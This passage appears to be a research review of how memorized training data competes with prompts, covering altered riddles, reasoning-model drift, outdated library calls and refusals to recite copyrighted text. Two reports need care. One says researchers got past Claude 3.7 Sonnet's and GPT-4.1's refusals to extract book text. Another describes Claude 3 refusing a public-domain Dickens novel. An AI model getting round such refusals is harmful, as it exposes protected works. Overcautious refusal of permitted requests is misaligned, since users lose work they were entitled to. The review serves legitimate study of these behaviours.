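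Misreading is harder to rule out, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model missed the changed word or ignored it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a second model to judge from the start of each response whether the first had taken in the altered conditions. They then calculated accuracy for only the responses where it had. On altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode took in the conditions 96.3% of the time but answered only 38.3% of those cases correctly. If the judge was reliable, most of Qwen3-32B's errors were not misreadings.

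Finally, the models may never have been trained on this kind of conflict. The PaLM results support this explanation, since one solved example greatly improved the larger models. But when Yan and colleagues added altered problems to the prompt as examples, the gap shrank only slightly. A more direct test would be to train a model on altered versions of some riddles and test it on altered versions of others, ranked by how well it had memorized the originals. Fascendini and colleagues list the effect of such training as an open question.

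### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering has had mixed success in preventing these errors, even though it gives the model a chance to detect the changed condition. It helped PaLM with proverbs and o1-preview with ciphers, but Yan and colleagues found little benefit on altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26.8% of them without extended reasoning and 25.1% with it.

Jang and colleagues found that reasoning often made matters worse. Some of the models they tested can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a fair comparison. Accuracy on their 80 altered puzzles was as follows:

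| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The models' reasoning shows how this happens. One puzzle changes the rabbit-breeding problem behind the Fibonacci sequence by making the rabbits permanently infertile. The model correctly concluded that their number stays the same when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it decided that the infertility was only temporary and used the Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

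To measure this drift, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, and counted the paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until these made up about 40% of the paragraphs, then fell sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, their share grew as the reasoning went on.

A tight limit on reasoning length raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from a mathematics competition from 29.6% to 51.5%, but reduced its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. A hint that the question contained no typing errors raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the hint's wording.

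The type of prompt may explain why reasoning helped PaLM and harmed some of these models. Wei and colleagues gave PaLM an example of reasoning that reached the right answer to a similar problem, whereas Qwen3 had to work out for itself that the usual solution didn't apply. Reasoning models also train on many problems for which the usual solution is correct, which could make them return to it. Jang and colleagues did not determine which part of the training was responsible.

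The reasoning models in these tests date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models but report that none used extended reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning would now close the gap.

### Facts that a document contradicts

Researchers have measured the strength of a model's prior most carefully for facts. They ask a model a question, show it a document that contradicts what it learned in training, and record which answer it gives. A similar conflict arises when a coding model's prompt includes documentation for a newer version of a library than the one the model learned.

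These tests differ from Memo Trap because the document is often wrong, so a model that sticks to its own answer may be doing what the user would want. A model is not necessarily harder to control just because it resists a false document more when it is more confident of a fact.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, used 1,294 questions on six subjects, such as drug doses and Olympic records. They measured prior strength as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without a document, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The higher this probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects. At −0.45, a rise of ten percentage points in the probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document.

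Wu and colleagues also varied how far the document departed from the true answer, for example by multiplying a dose by factors from 0.1 to 10. Models followed the more extreme values less often, so plausibility matters separately from prior strength. When the prompt told GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the document less often and its prior answer made more difference. Telling it to adhere strictly to the document reduced the influence of its prior answer.

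The same pattern exists before post-training. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, studied Pythia base models and measured how much added text changes the answer to a question q:

susceptibility(q) = average over contexts c of KL(p(answer | c, q), p(answer | q))

A susceptibility score of zero means that no added text changes the model's answer probabilities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, scores tended to be lower for facts that occurred more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.23. The correlation is weak because rare facts had both high and low scores, while very common facts rarely had high ones.

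As a control, Du and colleagues compared real names with invented ones that couldn't have appeared in the training data. For open questions, real names were significantly less susceptible on 73 of 122 topics. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real names. None of these models had post-training, so the resistance of familiar facts must come at least partly from pretraining.

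*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer post-trained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions. It used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in the models' training data. When a false statement simply preceded the question, four of the models accepted it almost every time, however famous the subject. Claude accepted 99.1% of the statements and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

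The subject's fame mattered more when the model had already given its own answer before seeing the false statement. In this setup, Claude accepted 85.1% of the false statements and GPT-5.5 accepted 84.0%. In all five models, the odds of acceptance fell by 31% to 40% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views. Acceptance fell most in Llama 4 Maverick, from 84.6% for obscure subjects to 53.8% for famous ones. The prompt said only that a new source disagreed and didn't tell the model which answer to prefer, so these results show resistance to evidence rather than to an instruction.

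It is also unclear whether the models detected the conflict when they accepted a false statement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests this directly, using only questions that all five of its models reliably answer from memory. It checks whether the model's answer or reasoning mentions that the supplied text conflicts with the answer the model gives from memory.

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, explicit instructions affected the models' answers much more than the fame of the fact did. The five models gave the document's false answer nearly 100% of the time when told to answer only from the document, so fame could have made almost no difference there. They still gave the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

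## Code and boilerplate

Coding models often write outdated library calls they learned in pretraining, but most of them switch when the prompt names the replacement. They have more trouble using the replacement correctly, mainly because they lack information about it.

Code differs from proverbs and riddles in two ways. First, much of it is formulaic, so a correct program often has to match existing code. Second, a completion tool, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, usually has no opportunity to refuse, because the programmer hasn't made a request in words. Code can therefore be used to test recitation and override, but rarely refusal.

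### Boilerplate and recitation

Boilerplate is code that programmers repeat with little or no change. Examples are the licence notice at the top of a file, the import statements that load libraries, and standard algorithms such as binary search.

A model can match existing boilerplate without having memorized it. Suppose a 60-token function leaves a programmer only five real choices, such as a variable's name, each with two equally common options. Two programmers working separately would write the same function one time in 32. If the training data holds hundreds of versions, a model that has only learned to program will almost certainly match one. Pappu and colleagues therefore needed a control model in their RLHF experiment on code completion. Licence notices are different because nobody could guess the exact wording of, for example, the GNU General Public License (GPL). A model that writes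 it out has memorized it, but a programmer who wants that licence needs an exact copy.

GitHub (2021) measured how often Copilot, its code completion tool, recited training data. It collected 453,780 Python suggestions from nearly 300 employees and searched the training data for overlaps of at least 60 "words". Each bracket or punctuation mark counted as a word, so 60 words came to about six lines of code. The overlap could include code that the user had already typed.

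The search found 473 suggestions, of which 185 remained after GitHub removed near-duplicates. GitHub sorted these 185 by hand and set aside 144 as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the usual way of doing a common task. It considered the other 41 recitations, which is about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks of use by one person.

GitHub judged that 78% of the distinct matches were not recitations, whereas the 50-token test on Wikipedia text raised no genuine false alarms. But GitHub excluded matches such as the Greek alphabet, which a model also has to memorize, so the 41 matches it counted as recitations are not a full count of memorized text.

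All 41 passages that Copilot recited occurred in at least ten training files, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which appeared in its training data more than 700,000 times. These counts fit the link between repetition and memorization, but GitHub didn't count the equally common passages that Copilot never recited. Copilot mostly recited near the start of a file, where it had little context. GitHub later required a file to have some content before Copilot made suggestions, which can reduce recitation without changing the model.

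GitHub also planned to build its search into Copilot so that users could see where a suggestion came from. It estimated that about 17% of the search's matches would be recitations. A filter that blocked every match would therefore block about five other suggestions for each recitation.

Recited code may also come with licence conditions that the user doesn't know about. According to *CodeGenLink* (2025), tools such as LiCoEval compare generated code with the model's training set. CodeGenLink instead searches the web for similar code and looks up its licence, so it works even when the training data is private. Both approaches rely on similarity, so they can wrongly flag boilerplate as copied.

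GitHub's figure is for a 2021 tool that suggested short pieces of code, so it is a poor guide to current coding agents, which write much more at a time. Agents can also copy code they have not memorized. All the coding assistants tested in *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) had internet access, so a match in their output could have come from a web page.

### The memorization barrier

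Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* that memorization can make supervised fine-tuning less effective. They say that a model that has already memorized much of its fine-tuning data starts from a state that is hard to leave with ordinary training, which they call a memorization barrier.

The study used two collections of programming tasks with answers. OriGen has 222,075 examples in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and Evol-CodeAlpaca has about 111,000 in several languages. The study measured how well a model had already learned an example by averaging the negative log probabilities of the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A low score means that the model predicted even the hardest tokens well. For comparison, the study also scored invented author profiles that couldn't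 have been in the model's training data.

The code scored much lower than the profiles. Its scores before and after fine-tuning also overlapped substantially, so the models already predicted much of the code well before fine-tuning.

A model can predict code well without having memorized it. Suppose a model gives 80 tokens of a 100-token program a probability of 0.999 and the other 20 a probability of 0.5. The score is only 0.69, but the model would recite the whole program about once in a million tries. The profiles are also a weak baseline because they are English prose, which is less formulaic than code. Newly written Verilog would have been a fairer comparison.

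The table gives the percentage of human-written Verilog problems that DeepSeek-Coder 7B solved. The first row is for the model after instruction training but before fine-tuning on OriGen.

| | On one try | At least once in ten tries | On all ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |

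Any model whose answers vary will do better with ten tries than with one, so the gap between 42.6 and 57.8 doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning was ineffective, though Wang, Chen and colleagues take it as a sign of that. Ordinary fine-tuning also improved all three scores. Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. It reports that CodeLlama, after ordinary fine-tuning, solved 48.7% of the problems at least twice in ten tries but 44.0% at least once.

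Their best evidence for a barrier is that the fine-tuned model solved substantially more problems on one try when they left out the 10% of OriGen with the lowest scores. The best share to remove was 10% for DeepSeek-Coder and about 20% for CodeLlama. They didn't try removing a random 10%, so the gain may not depend on memorization.

Their method keeps all the data and adds a penalty called an information bottleneck:

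loss = SFT loss + α × (KL(q(z | h), N) − β × average ln p(answer | z))

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer as it processes a task, and z is a compressed summary of h that a small added network produces. The KL term measures how far q, the distribution of z, is from a fixed normal distribution N, so it penalizes details of the particular task in z. The last term rewards keeping information in z that helps predict the answer. For OriGen, α was 0.1 and β was 0.02.

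The method mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The share of problems solved on all ten tries rose from 27.6% to 48.1%, while the share solved at least once fell slightly. The gains on Python were smaller. Llama 3 8B solved 61.6% of problems on one try, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The method also more than halved the distance between the model's internal states for the most and least memorized examples. However, the penalty pulls every example toward the same distribution, so the reduction doesn't show that memorization caused the original problem.

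None of these results shows that strong memories resist change, because the fine-tuning data never contradicted what the model had memorized. The target was the same code the model already predicted well, and SFT barely changes predictions that are already nearly certain.

That explains why the examples were of little use, but not why removing them helped, since examples that barely change the model should do no harm. The removed examples may have had other faults, such as being short or nearly identical. To test for resistance, researchers could train a model to continue memorized programs in a new way and check whether the most strongly memorized programs take more training.

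### Old calls and their replacements

A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that programmers can call by name and the rules for using them. When the maintainers replace a function, they usually deprecate the old one first, meaning it still works but new code shouldn't use it. If a model is trained on years of public code, its training data often includes both versions.

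PyTorch has renamed its least-squares function twice, from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and then to `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes a function that checks that PyTorch is at least version 1.9, the 2021 release, and then calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

Suppose a model completing that function has just written "torch." and gives "lstsq" a probability of 0.6 and "linalg" 0.3. If it always takes the most likely token, it will write the old call every time, even though it has learned the new one. An instruction that triples the odds of "linalg" over "lstsq" would reverse the choice. If the new call had been absent from the training data and "linalg" had a probability of 0.00001, the instruction would have to multiply the odds by more than 60,000. As with RLHF, the difficulty of changing the model's output depends mostly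 on how rare the alternative is.

Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how often models use old calls. They collected 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries and found 28,125 functions in public code that used one or the other. They gave seven models the lines before the call and asked for the next line, without mentioning that any call was out of date. They counted only completions that used the old or the new call, which were between 9% and 23% of the total, depending on the model.

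The models wrote the old call 70% to 90% of the time when the original function used it, and 9% to 18% of the time when the original used the new call. The surrounding code therefore strongly influenced which call they wrote. Matching that code may be reasonable in an old program, where a new call might not work.

Wang, Huang and colleagues then took the cases in which a model had written the old call in up-to-date code and added a comment that named the replacement and told the model to use it. GPT-3.5 switched in 97.2% of these cases, CodeLlama 7B in 95.5% and the smallest model, CodeGen 350M, in 25.7%. The instruction was very effective in the stronger models, but post-training may not be the reason, since the CodeLlama version had been trained further on Python, not trained to follow instructions.

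Using the new call correctly was harder. Only 20.5% of GPT-3.5's corrected lines matched the original programmer's line, compared with 43.3% of CodeLlama's. Some of the other lines may have been valid alternatives, but many had the wrong arguments.

Counts in public code roughly indicate how often each call occurs in training data. The last column shows the range across models, again counting only completions that used either call.

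| Library | Functions with the old call | Functions with the new call | Old share | Models' use of the old call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 245 | 1,458 | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 567 | 2,988 | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 1,491 | 4,830 | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 904 | 1,329 | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 4,726 | 6,406 | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 985 | 1,197 | 45% | under 20% |
| pandas | 69 | 69 | 50% | 30–80% |
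| Transformers | 100 | 63 | 61% | 40–100% |

Models tended to use old calls more in libraries where old calls were more common, though SciPy and scikit-learn were exceptions. The test's design probably explains part of this pattern. The prompts came from these same functions, so a library with more old functions also had more prompts in which the surrounding code pointed to the old call. Wang, Huang and colleagues emphasize a different cause: some replacements appear in almost the same surroundings as the old call. This overlap was greatest in the Transformers library, where the surrounding code does little to indicate which call belongs.

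### Naming a version or supplying documentation

Programmers more often specify a library version than a replacement call. Misra and colleagues wrote 328 problems that each required a particular version of one of 26 libraries, and tested the models' answers by running the code. Most of the versions were old enough for the models to have seen them in training. In one problem, GPT-4o mini used the setting `bw` even though the prompt asked for version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, which replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

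The best models solved only about half the problems, even though every prompt named the version. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5%, and 58.5% when the researchers added documentation from an automatic search. The search found only about half the relevant pages, so complete documentation might have helped more. Showing GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test and letting it try again raised its score to 63.4%.

Competition from older forms doesn't explain all of these failures. Problems about newly added features were the hardest, and those features have no older form. Misra and colleagues also didn't test the same problems without the version number, so their results don't show how much the number helped.

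*LibEvoBench* (2026) makes that comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A description of the needed function raised their scores by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number gave no further gain. The version number changed the models' answers without making them more accurate. This suggests that the models followed the instruction but lacked the information to carry it out correctly.

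Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the change in the prompt. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) does this with invented updates, which no model can have seen in training. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) objects that such updates are unrealistic and cites a task that gives NumPy's sorting function `argsort` a made-up "reverse" setting.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real library changes. The changes all came from versions released after December 2023, and the models were trained on data from before then. When given only a short notice of the change, the models tried to follow it in 74.6% of their programs, and 42.6% of those programs ran. When the models were also given full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%.

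For deprecated calls, also asking the models to reason and check their work raised the share of programs that used the replacement to 99.2%. With that prompt, only 195 of the 2,970 programs across all types of change ignored the update. About 32 of these, or 1% of all programs, used only the old call. Another 82 or so left out the required change, which could also reflect older usage the models had learned.

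Changes to existing functions seemed hardest. Even with documentation, only 58.2% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a function with the same name but different settings conflicts more strongly with what the model remembers. But one model, CodeLlama 13B, pulled the average down with a rate of 14.3%. Without it, the average is about 63% for both changed and entirely new functions. A new function has no old version to remember, so most of the remaining errors probably have causes other than memorization.

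None of these tests measured how probable the old call was and then checked how often documentation overrode it, as ClashEval did for facts. They show that a clear instruction easily overrides old calls, but not whether the most strongly learned ones are harder to override.

### Training a model to drop old calls

Developers can also train a model to stop using old calls, so that users don't have to mention them. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He et al., 2026) compared eight ways of doing this on three small coding models. It used prompts for which a model had written the old call at least once in five tries. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, with its score on HumanEval, a general programming test, in the last column.

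| Training | Completions with the old call | Completions with the new call | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8 |
| DPO | 10.7% | 27.6% | 47.0 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2 |
| Editing in the new call | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3 |

In the DPO pairs, the preferred response was "I don't know" and the rejected response contained the old call. Gradient difference lowers the probability of completions with the old call while training the model on its own other completions for the same prompts. The last row shows a model-editing method that Liu and colleagues included for comparison. It trains the model to write the new call, and here it nearly destroyed the model's general programming ability.

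Gradient difference worked almost as well in code the model hadn't trained on, where use of the old call fell from 33.9% to 5.1%, so the model had learned to avoid the call in general, not just after particular prompts.

The starting rate did not predict how well the training would work. Before gradient difference training, Qwen used old calls at similar rates in the PyTorch and SciPy prompts, 34.3% and 31.7%. Afterwards, the rates were 6.3% and 19.5%. The drop may have been smaller for SciPy because it had fewer training examples.

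Liu and colleagues also found that calls deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated earlier. The model had seen many uses of the later-deprecated calls and probably few of their replacements. This fits the prediction that a habit is hardest to change when the alternative is rare, although the two groups of calls may differ in other ways.

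## Refusals to recite lyrics, poems and books

Some models refuse nearly every request for copyrighted text, while others recite most of a famous book when asked. The tests so far don't show whether refusal becomes less reliable as memorization gets stronger, because none of them measured how well each model had memorized each text. In a study of song lyrics, two models refused most often in the language whose songs they had probably memorized best, and another did the opposite.

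### Four outcomes of a request

When asked for a song's lyrics, a model can refuse, recite them, or invent lyrics and present them as real. An output filter can also block the response.

A tester who counts only recitations can't tell good refusal from poor memory. Suppose testers ask two imaginary models for the same 100 songs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Songs the model knows by heart | 5 | 80 |
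| Known songs it refuses to recite | 1 | 76 |
| Songs it recites | 4 | 4 |
| Recitation rate for all songs | 4% | 4% |
| Recitation rate for known songs | 80% | 5% |

Both models recite 4% of the songs. Model A makes up lyrics for the 95 songs it hasn't memorized and recites nearly all of the rest, while Model B refuses almost all requests for songs it has memorized.

The more useful figure is therefore how often the model recites texts it has demonstrably memorized. Researchers can identify these texts from the base model's probabilities, but for a closed model they need indirect evidence, such as text it recites after further fine-tuning. The main studies of refusal used rougher proxies for memorization, such as a song's language or a book's copyright status.

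### Song lyrics in four languages

*Beyond English* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for the lyrics of popular songs in English, Chinese, Korean and French. The researchers made each request in all four languages, giving only the song's title and singer. They scored the overlap between each response and the real lyrics from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that the two share in order. For three of the models, GPT-4o also estimated how much of the lyrics was invented.

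The table shows the results for requests in English. Each cell gives the share of requests refused, then the average overlap.

| Model | English songs | Chinese songs | Korean songs | French songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 0.06 | 100%, 0.08 | 100%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100%, 0.11 | 100%, 0.07 | 100%, 0.09 | 100%, 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94%, 0.08 | 20%, 0.10 | 26%, 0.07 | 64%, 0.12 |
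| Gemini 2.0 | 16%, 0.56 | 0%, 0.34 | 0%, 0.25 | 0%, 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0%, 0.51 | 16%, 0.11 | 2%, 0.24 | 48%, 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0%, 0.28 | 0%, 0.05 | 0%, 0.20 | 0%, 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 2%, 0.23 | 0%, 0.07 | 0%, 0.23 | 0%, 0.15 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every request in the table and still had overlap scores of up to 0.11, so a score of about 0.1 is no evidence of recitation. GPT-3.5 scored no higher than that on Korean songs, although it refused only 26% of those requests, because it mostly made the lyrics up. GPT-4o classified 97% of GPT-3.5's Korean lyrics as invented. A tester who measured only overlap would have concluded that GPT-3.5 protected Korean songs as well as English ones.

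The models had probably memorized the English songs best. GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama each invented a smaller share of the lyrics for English songs (22% to 27%) than for songs in other languages, and Mixtral, which almost never refused, recited English songs most accurately. If control weakened with memorization, English songs should have had the lowest refusal rates, but in GPT-3.5 and Gemini they had the highest. Llama's results fit the hypothesis better, since it refused none of the English songs and about half of the French ones.

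Language is a crude measure of memorization, though, because other things also differ between languages. For example, developers may have written most of their refusal examples in English. The method of counting refusals may also have affected Llama's result. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as a refusal if it matches a list of phrases such as "I am sorry". If Chen and colleagues used a similar list, they would have counted as refusals any responses in which Llama apologized for not knowing a French song.

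Gemini's results show why refusal and recitation need separate measures. It refused English songs more often than songs in any other language, yet recited them most accurately. If its refusals scored about 0.07, like GPT-4o's, its answers for the remaining English songs averaged about 0.65.

Whether a model refused sometimes depended more on the language of the request than on the song. When asked for Chinese songs, GPT-3.5 refused 14% of requests written in Korean, 20% in English, 28% in Chinese and 96% in French. The songs and the model were the same, so the strength of memorization can't explain the difference. Refusal training seems to have covered some ways of asking much better than others.

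Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap. It refused every request in English for a Korean song but only 28% of requests in Chinese. Its overlap score stayed at 0.10, so when it did not refuse, it invented lyrics instead of reciting them. Chen and colleagues write that French requests led to the most refusals in every model, but their figures contradict this. Llama, for instance, refused French songs least often when the request was in French.

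All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Books under copyright and in the public domain

Another way to separate refusal from poor memory is to ask for public-domain books. There is no legal reason to refuse these, so the amount a model recites roughly indicates how much it could recite from other books.

*LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seven chat models would recite text from 40 popular books, 20 copyrighted and 20 in the public domain. Most prompts asked for the text directly, for example by requesting a full first chapter, and a few disguised the request. The researchers counted only matches longer than 160 characters, a threshold from German copyright law, and tolerated isolated single-word changes. The table gives the average number of characters recited per book for five of the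 models.

| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2 70B | 697 | 1,899 | 0.367 |
| Vicuna 13B | 522 | 3,447 | 0.151 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4 | 159 | 0.022 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 recited similar amounts of copyrighted text, but GPT-4 recited 17 times as much as Llama 2 from the public-domain books. GPT-4 therefore seems to have withheld far more of the copyrighted text it could recite.

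Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 tests more directly whether stronger memorization weakens control. GPT-4 recited about 12 times as much as GPT-3.5 from both sets of books. Its output of copyrighted text rose in proportion to what it could recite, so there is no sign that control was weaker in the model that had memorized more. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that larger models consistently recited more copyrighted text, but that the ratio didn't follow the same trend.

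A low ratio doesn't prove that a model refuses, however. Public-domain books are probably easier to find in full online, so models may have memorized them better, and the 160-character minimum, about 40 tokens, magnifies any such difference. If a model gives each token of a public-domain passage a probability of 0.99 and each token of a copyrighted passage 0.9, it will recite the first passage 67% of the time and the second 1.5% of the time. Without refusing anything, this model would have a ratio of 0.022, almost exactly GPT-4's.

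Alpaca's ratio was as low as GPT-4's, but Mueller and colleagues found that it still quoted copyrighted books, in excerpts that almost never exceeded 160 characters. The evidence that the GPT models treated copyrighted books differently is stronger, because Llama 2's ratio was 16 times as high on the same books. But the ratio compares amounts of text, so it can't show how much of the difference came from refusals and how much from a filter.

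Refusals can also be mistaken. Liu and colleagues assembled test sets of texts with different copyright statuses, including 100 public-domain bestsellers, 50 copyrighted ones and 20 whose status depends on the country. In one example, a user asked Claude 3 for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The model declined on the grounds that this would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material", although Charles Dickens published the novel in 1859 and it is in the public domain everywhere.

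This single example shows that a model can refuse to recite a text that is both very famous and free to copy, though it can't show how common such errors are. The model probably reacted to the kind of request and not to the book's copyright status. ParaPO had a comparable side effect, since it nearly eliminated quotation from public-domain works as well.

### Direct requests to deployed systems

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Each model was given the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asked to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. After repeated requests for more, Gemini produced 76.8% of the book and Grok 70.3%, counting only long, nearly exact passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the direct request. The researchers later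 got around those refusals and recovered amounts ranging from part of one chapter to nearly the whole book.

Gemini and Grok clearly failed to refuse requests for text from one of the world's best-known copyrighted books, but these results are unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the text.

Refusal of the opening request does not explain all of those low figures, because Gemini and Grok complied with that request for the books in the study. When either model had a low yield, it may not have memorized the book well, or it may have refused or triggered a filter later.

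Ahmed and colleagues couldn't test whether models refuse to recite weakly memorized books more often, because they had no matching group of such books. They mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized strongly, since they wanted to know whether extraction was possible at all. Llama's memorization of a book also poorly predicts how well other companies' models have memorized it, as the coverage figures for *The Alchemist* showed. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four models, since they used different settings for each.

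### Whether fame makes refusal more likely

Famous texts tend to be strongly memorized because so many pages quote them. But fame could also make refusal more reliable. To refuse, a model has to recognize that a request is for protected text, which should be easier with a title that its training data often describes as copyrighted. Developers writing example refusals would also probably think of the most famous books and songs first.

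If so, fame makes a model more likely to refuse a request, but also more likely to recite the text when it doesn't refuse. Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests for a passage from an obscure novel and 90% of requests for one from a famous novel. When it doesn't refuse, it recites the obscure passage 1% of the time and the famous one 90% of the time. The user then gets the obscure passage in 0.5% of attempts and the famous one in 9%, which is 18 times as often, even though the model refuses requests for the famous one more often.

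One of the few published results on popularity comes from a 2023 study by Karamolegkou and colleagues. According to Mueller and colleagues, it found that models reproduced more text from more popular books. This could mean refusal is weaker for popular books, but better memorization of those books would produce the same result even if refusal were stronger.

The other evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 refused English songs most often, and Claude 3 refused to recite a famous novel that it was free to recite. Both results fit the idea that models refuse more when they recognize a work. But Llama 3 never refused an English song, and newer versions of Gemini and Grok continued *Harry Potter* without refusing. Perhaps fame makes refusal more likely only if the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests.

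To separate the effects of fame and memorization on refusal, researchers would need texts that have one without the other. A software licence is strongly memorized but few people would call it famous, while a new bestseller may be famous before much of its text is online. Researchers could also request each text twice, once by its title and once with an unlabelled excerpt. If fame matters because the model recognizes titles, it should refuse requests by title more often. If memorization itself weakens refusal, the model should refuse strongly memorized texts less often with either kind of request.

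### Filters outside the model

Developers combine refusal with other protections. In a copyright case brought by book authors, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes four protections in total. OpenAI removes repeated passages from its training data and adjusts pretraining to discourage memorization, both of which affect what the model knows. It then trains models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted content, and a filter checks the output as the model writes it.

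OpenAI calls the refusal training "enormously successful" based on its internal evaluations, but gives no refusal rate with that claim. It is also arguing its side of a lawsuit, and the case covers older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

The filter complicates any test of a deployed product. Comparing every response with the full training data would take too much computation, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a sequence is on a list. It catches every listed sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. OpenAI built the list from the passages that its models were most likely to recite, according to internal tests.

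The filter therefore acts mostly on strongly memorized text. If refusals failed more often for such text, the filter could hide this from a tester who saw only the final output.

A filter that looks for exact sequences may also let through a copy with a few changed words, depending on how it divides up the text. Another method, MemFree, blocks any word that would complete a listed sequence as the model generates text. When Liu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 and asked for the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model repeatedly began to recite the passage, was blocked, and filled the gaps with invented details about the characters.

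Liu and colleagues propose software that intervenes earlier. It compares the request, or the text written so far, with a statistical model of each protected work. If a long enough stretch probably matches, the software looks up the work's copyright status online. If the work is still under copyright, the software shows the language model examples of how to refuse. The lookup could prevent mistakes like the one with *A Tale of Two Cities*. But these refusals depend on the outside software, so they aren't evidence of how well post-training controls the model.

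### Evidence from court cases and real use

GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as one in which simple prompts were enough to obtain the text. If so, neither refusals nor filters reliably stopped ordinary requests for those songs. GPT-4o's perfect refusal rate in the lyrics study is compatible with this, because that study included no German songs or German requests.

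The court found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's output and the memorized lyrics in the model can infringe copyright. On that reasoning, a model that refused every request could still contain an unlawful copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

In the United States, lawyers and experts have searched real ChatGPT conversations for recited text. The figures below come from OpenAI's court filings, including those it attributes to its opponents. The results for books are from its brief in the authors' case, and those for news articles are from its memorandum of the same title (2026) in a group of cases brought by The New York Times and other publishers.

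| Text and who searched | Conversations searched | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Books, the authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |
| News articles, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| News articles, the publishers' experts | not given | not given | 0.000002% to 0.00011% |

Recitation of these works was evidently very rare in the conversations the two sides searched. But the figures don't show how many users asked for the text, so we can't calculate how often refusal failed. If 1,000 of the 20 million conversations included a request for a passage from one of the books, the 14 matches would mean that ChatGPT recited text in 1.4% of those cases, whereas if only 20 did, the rate would be 70%.

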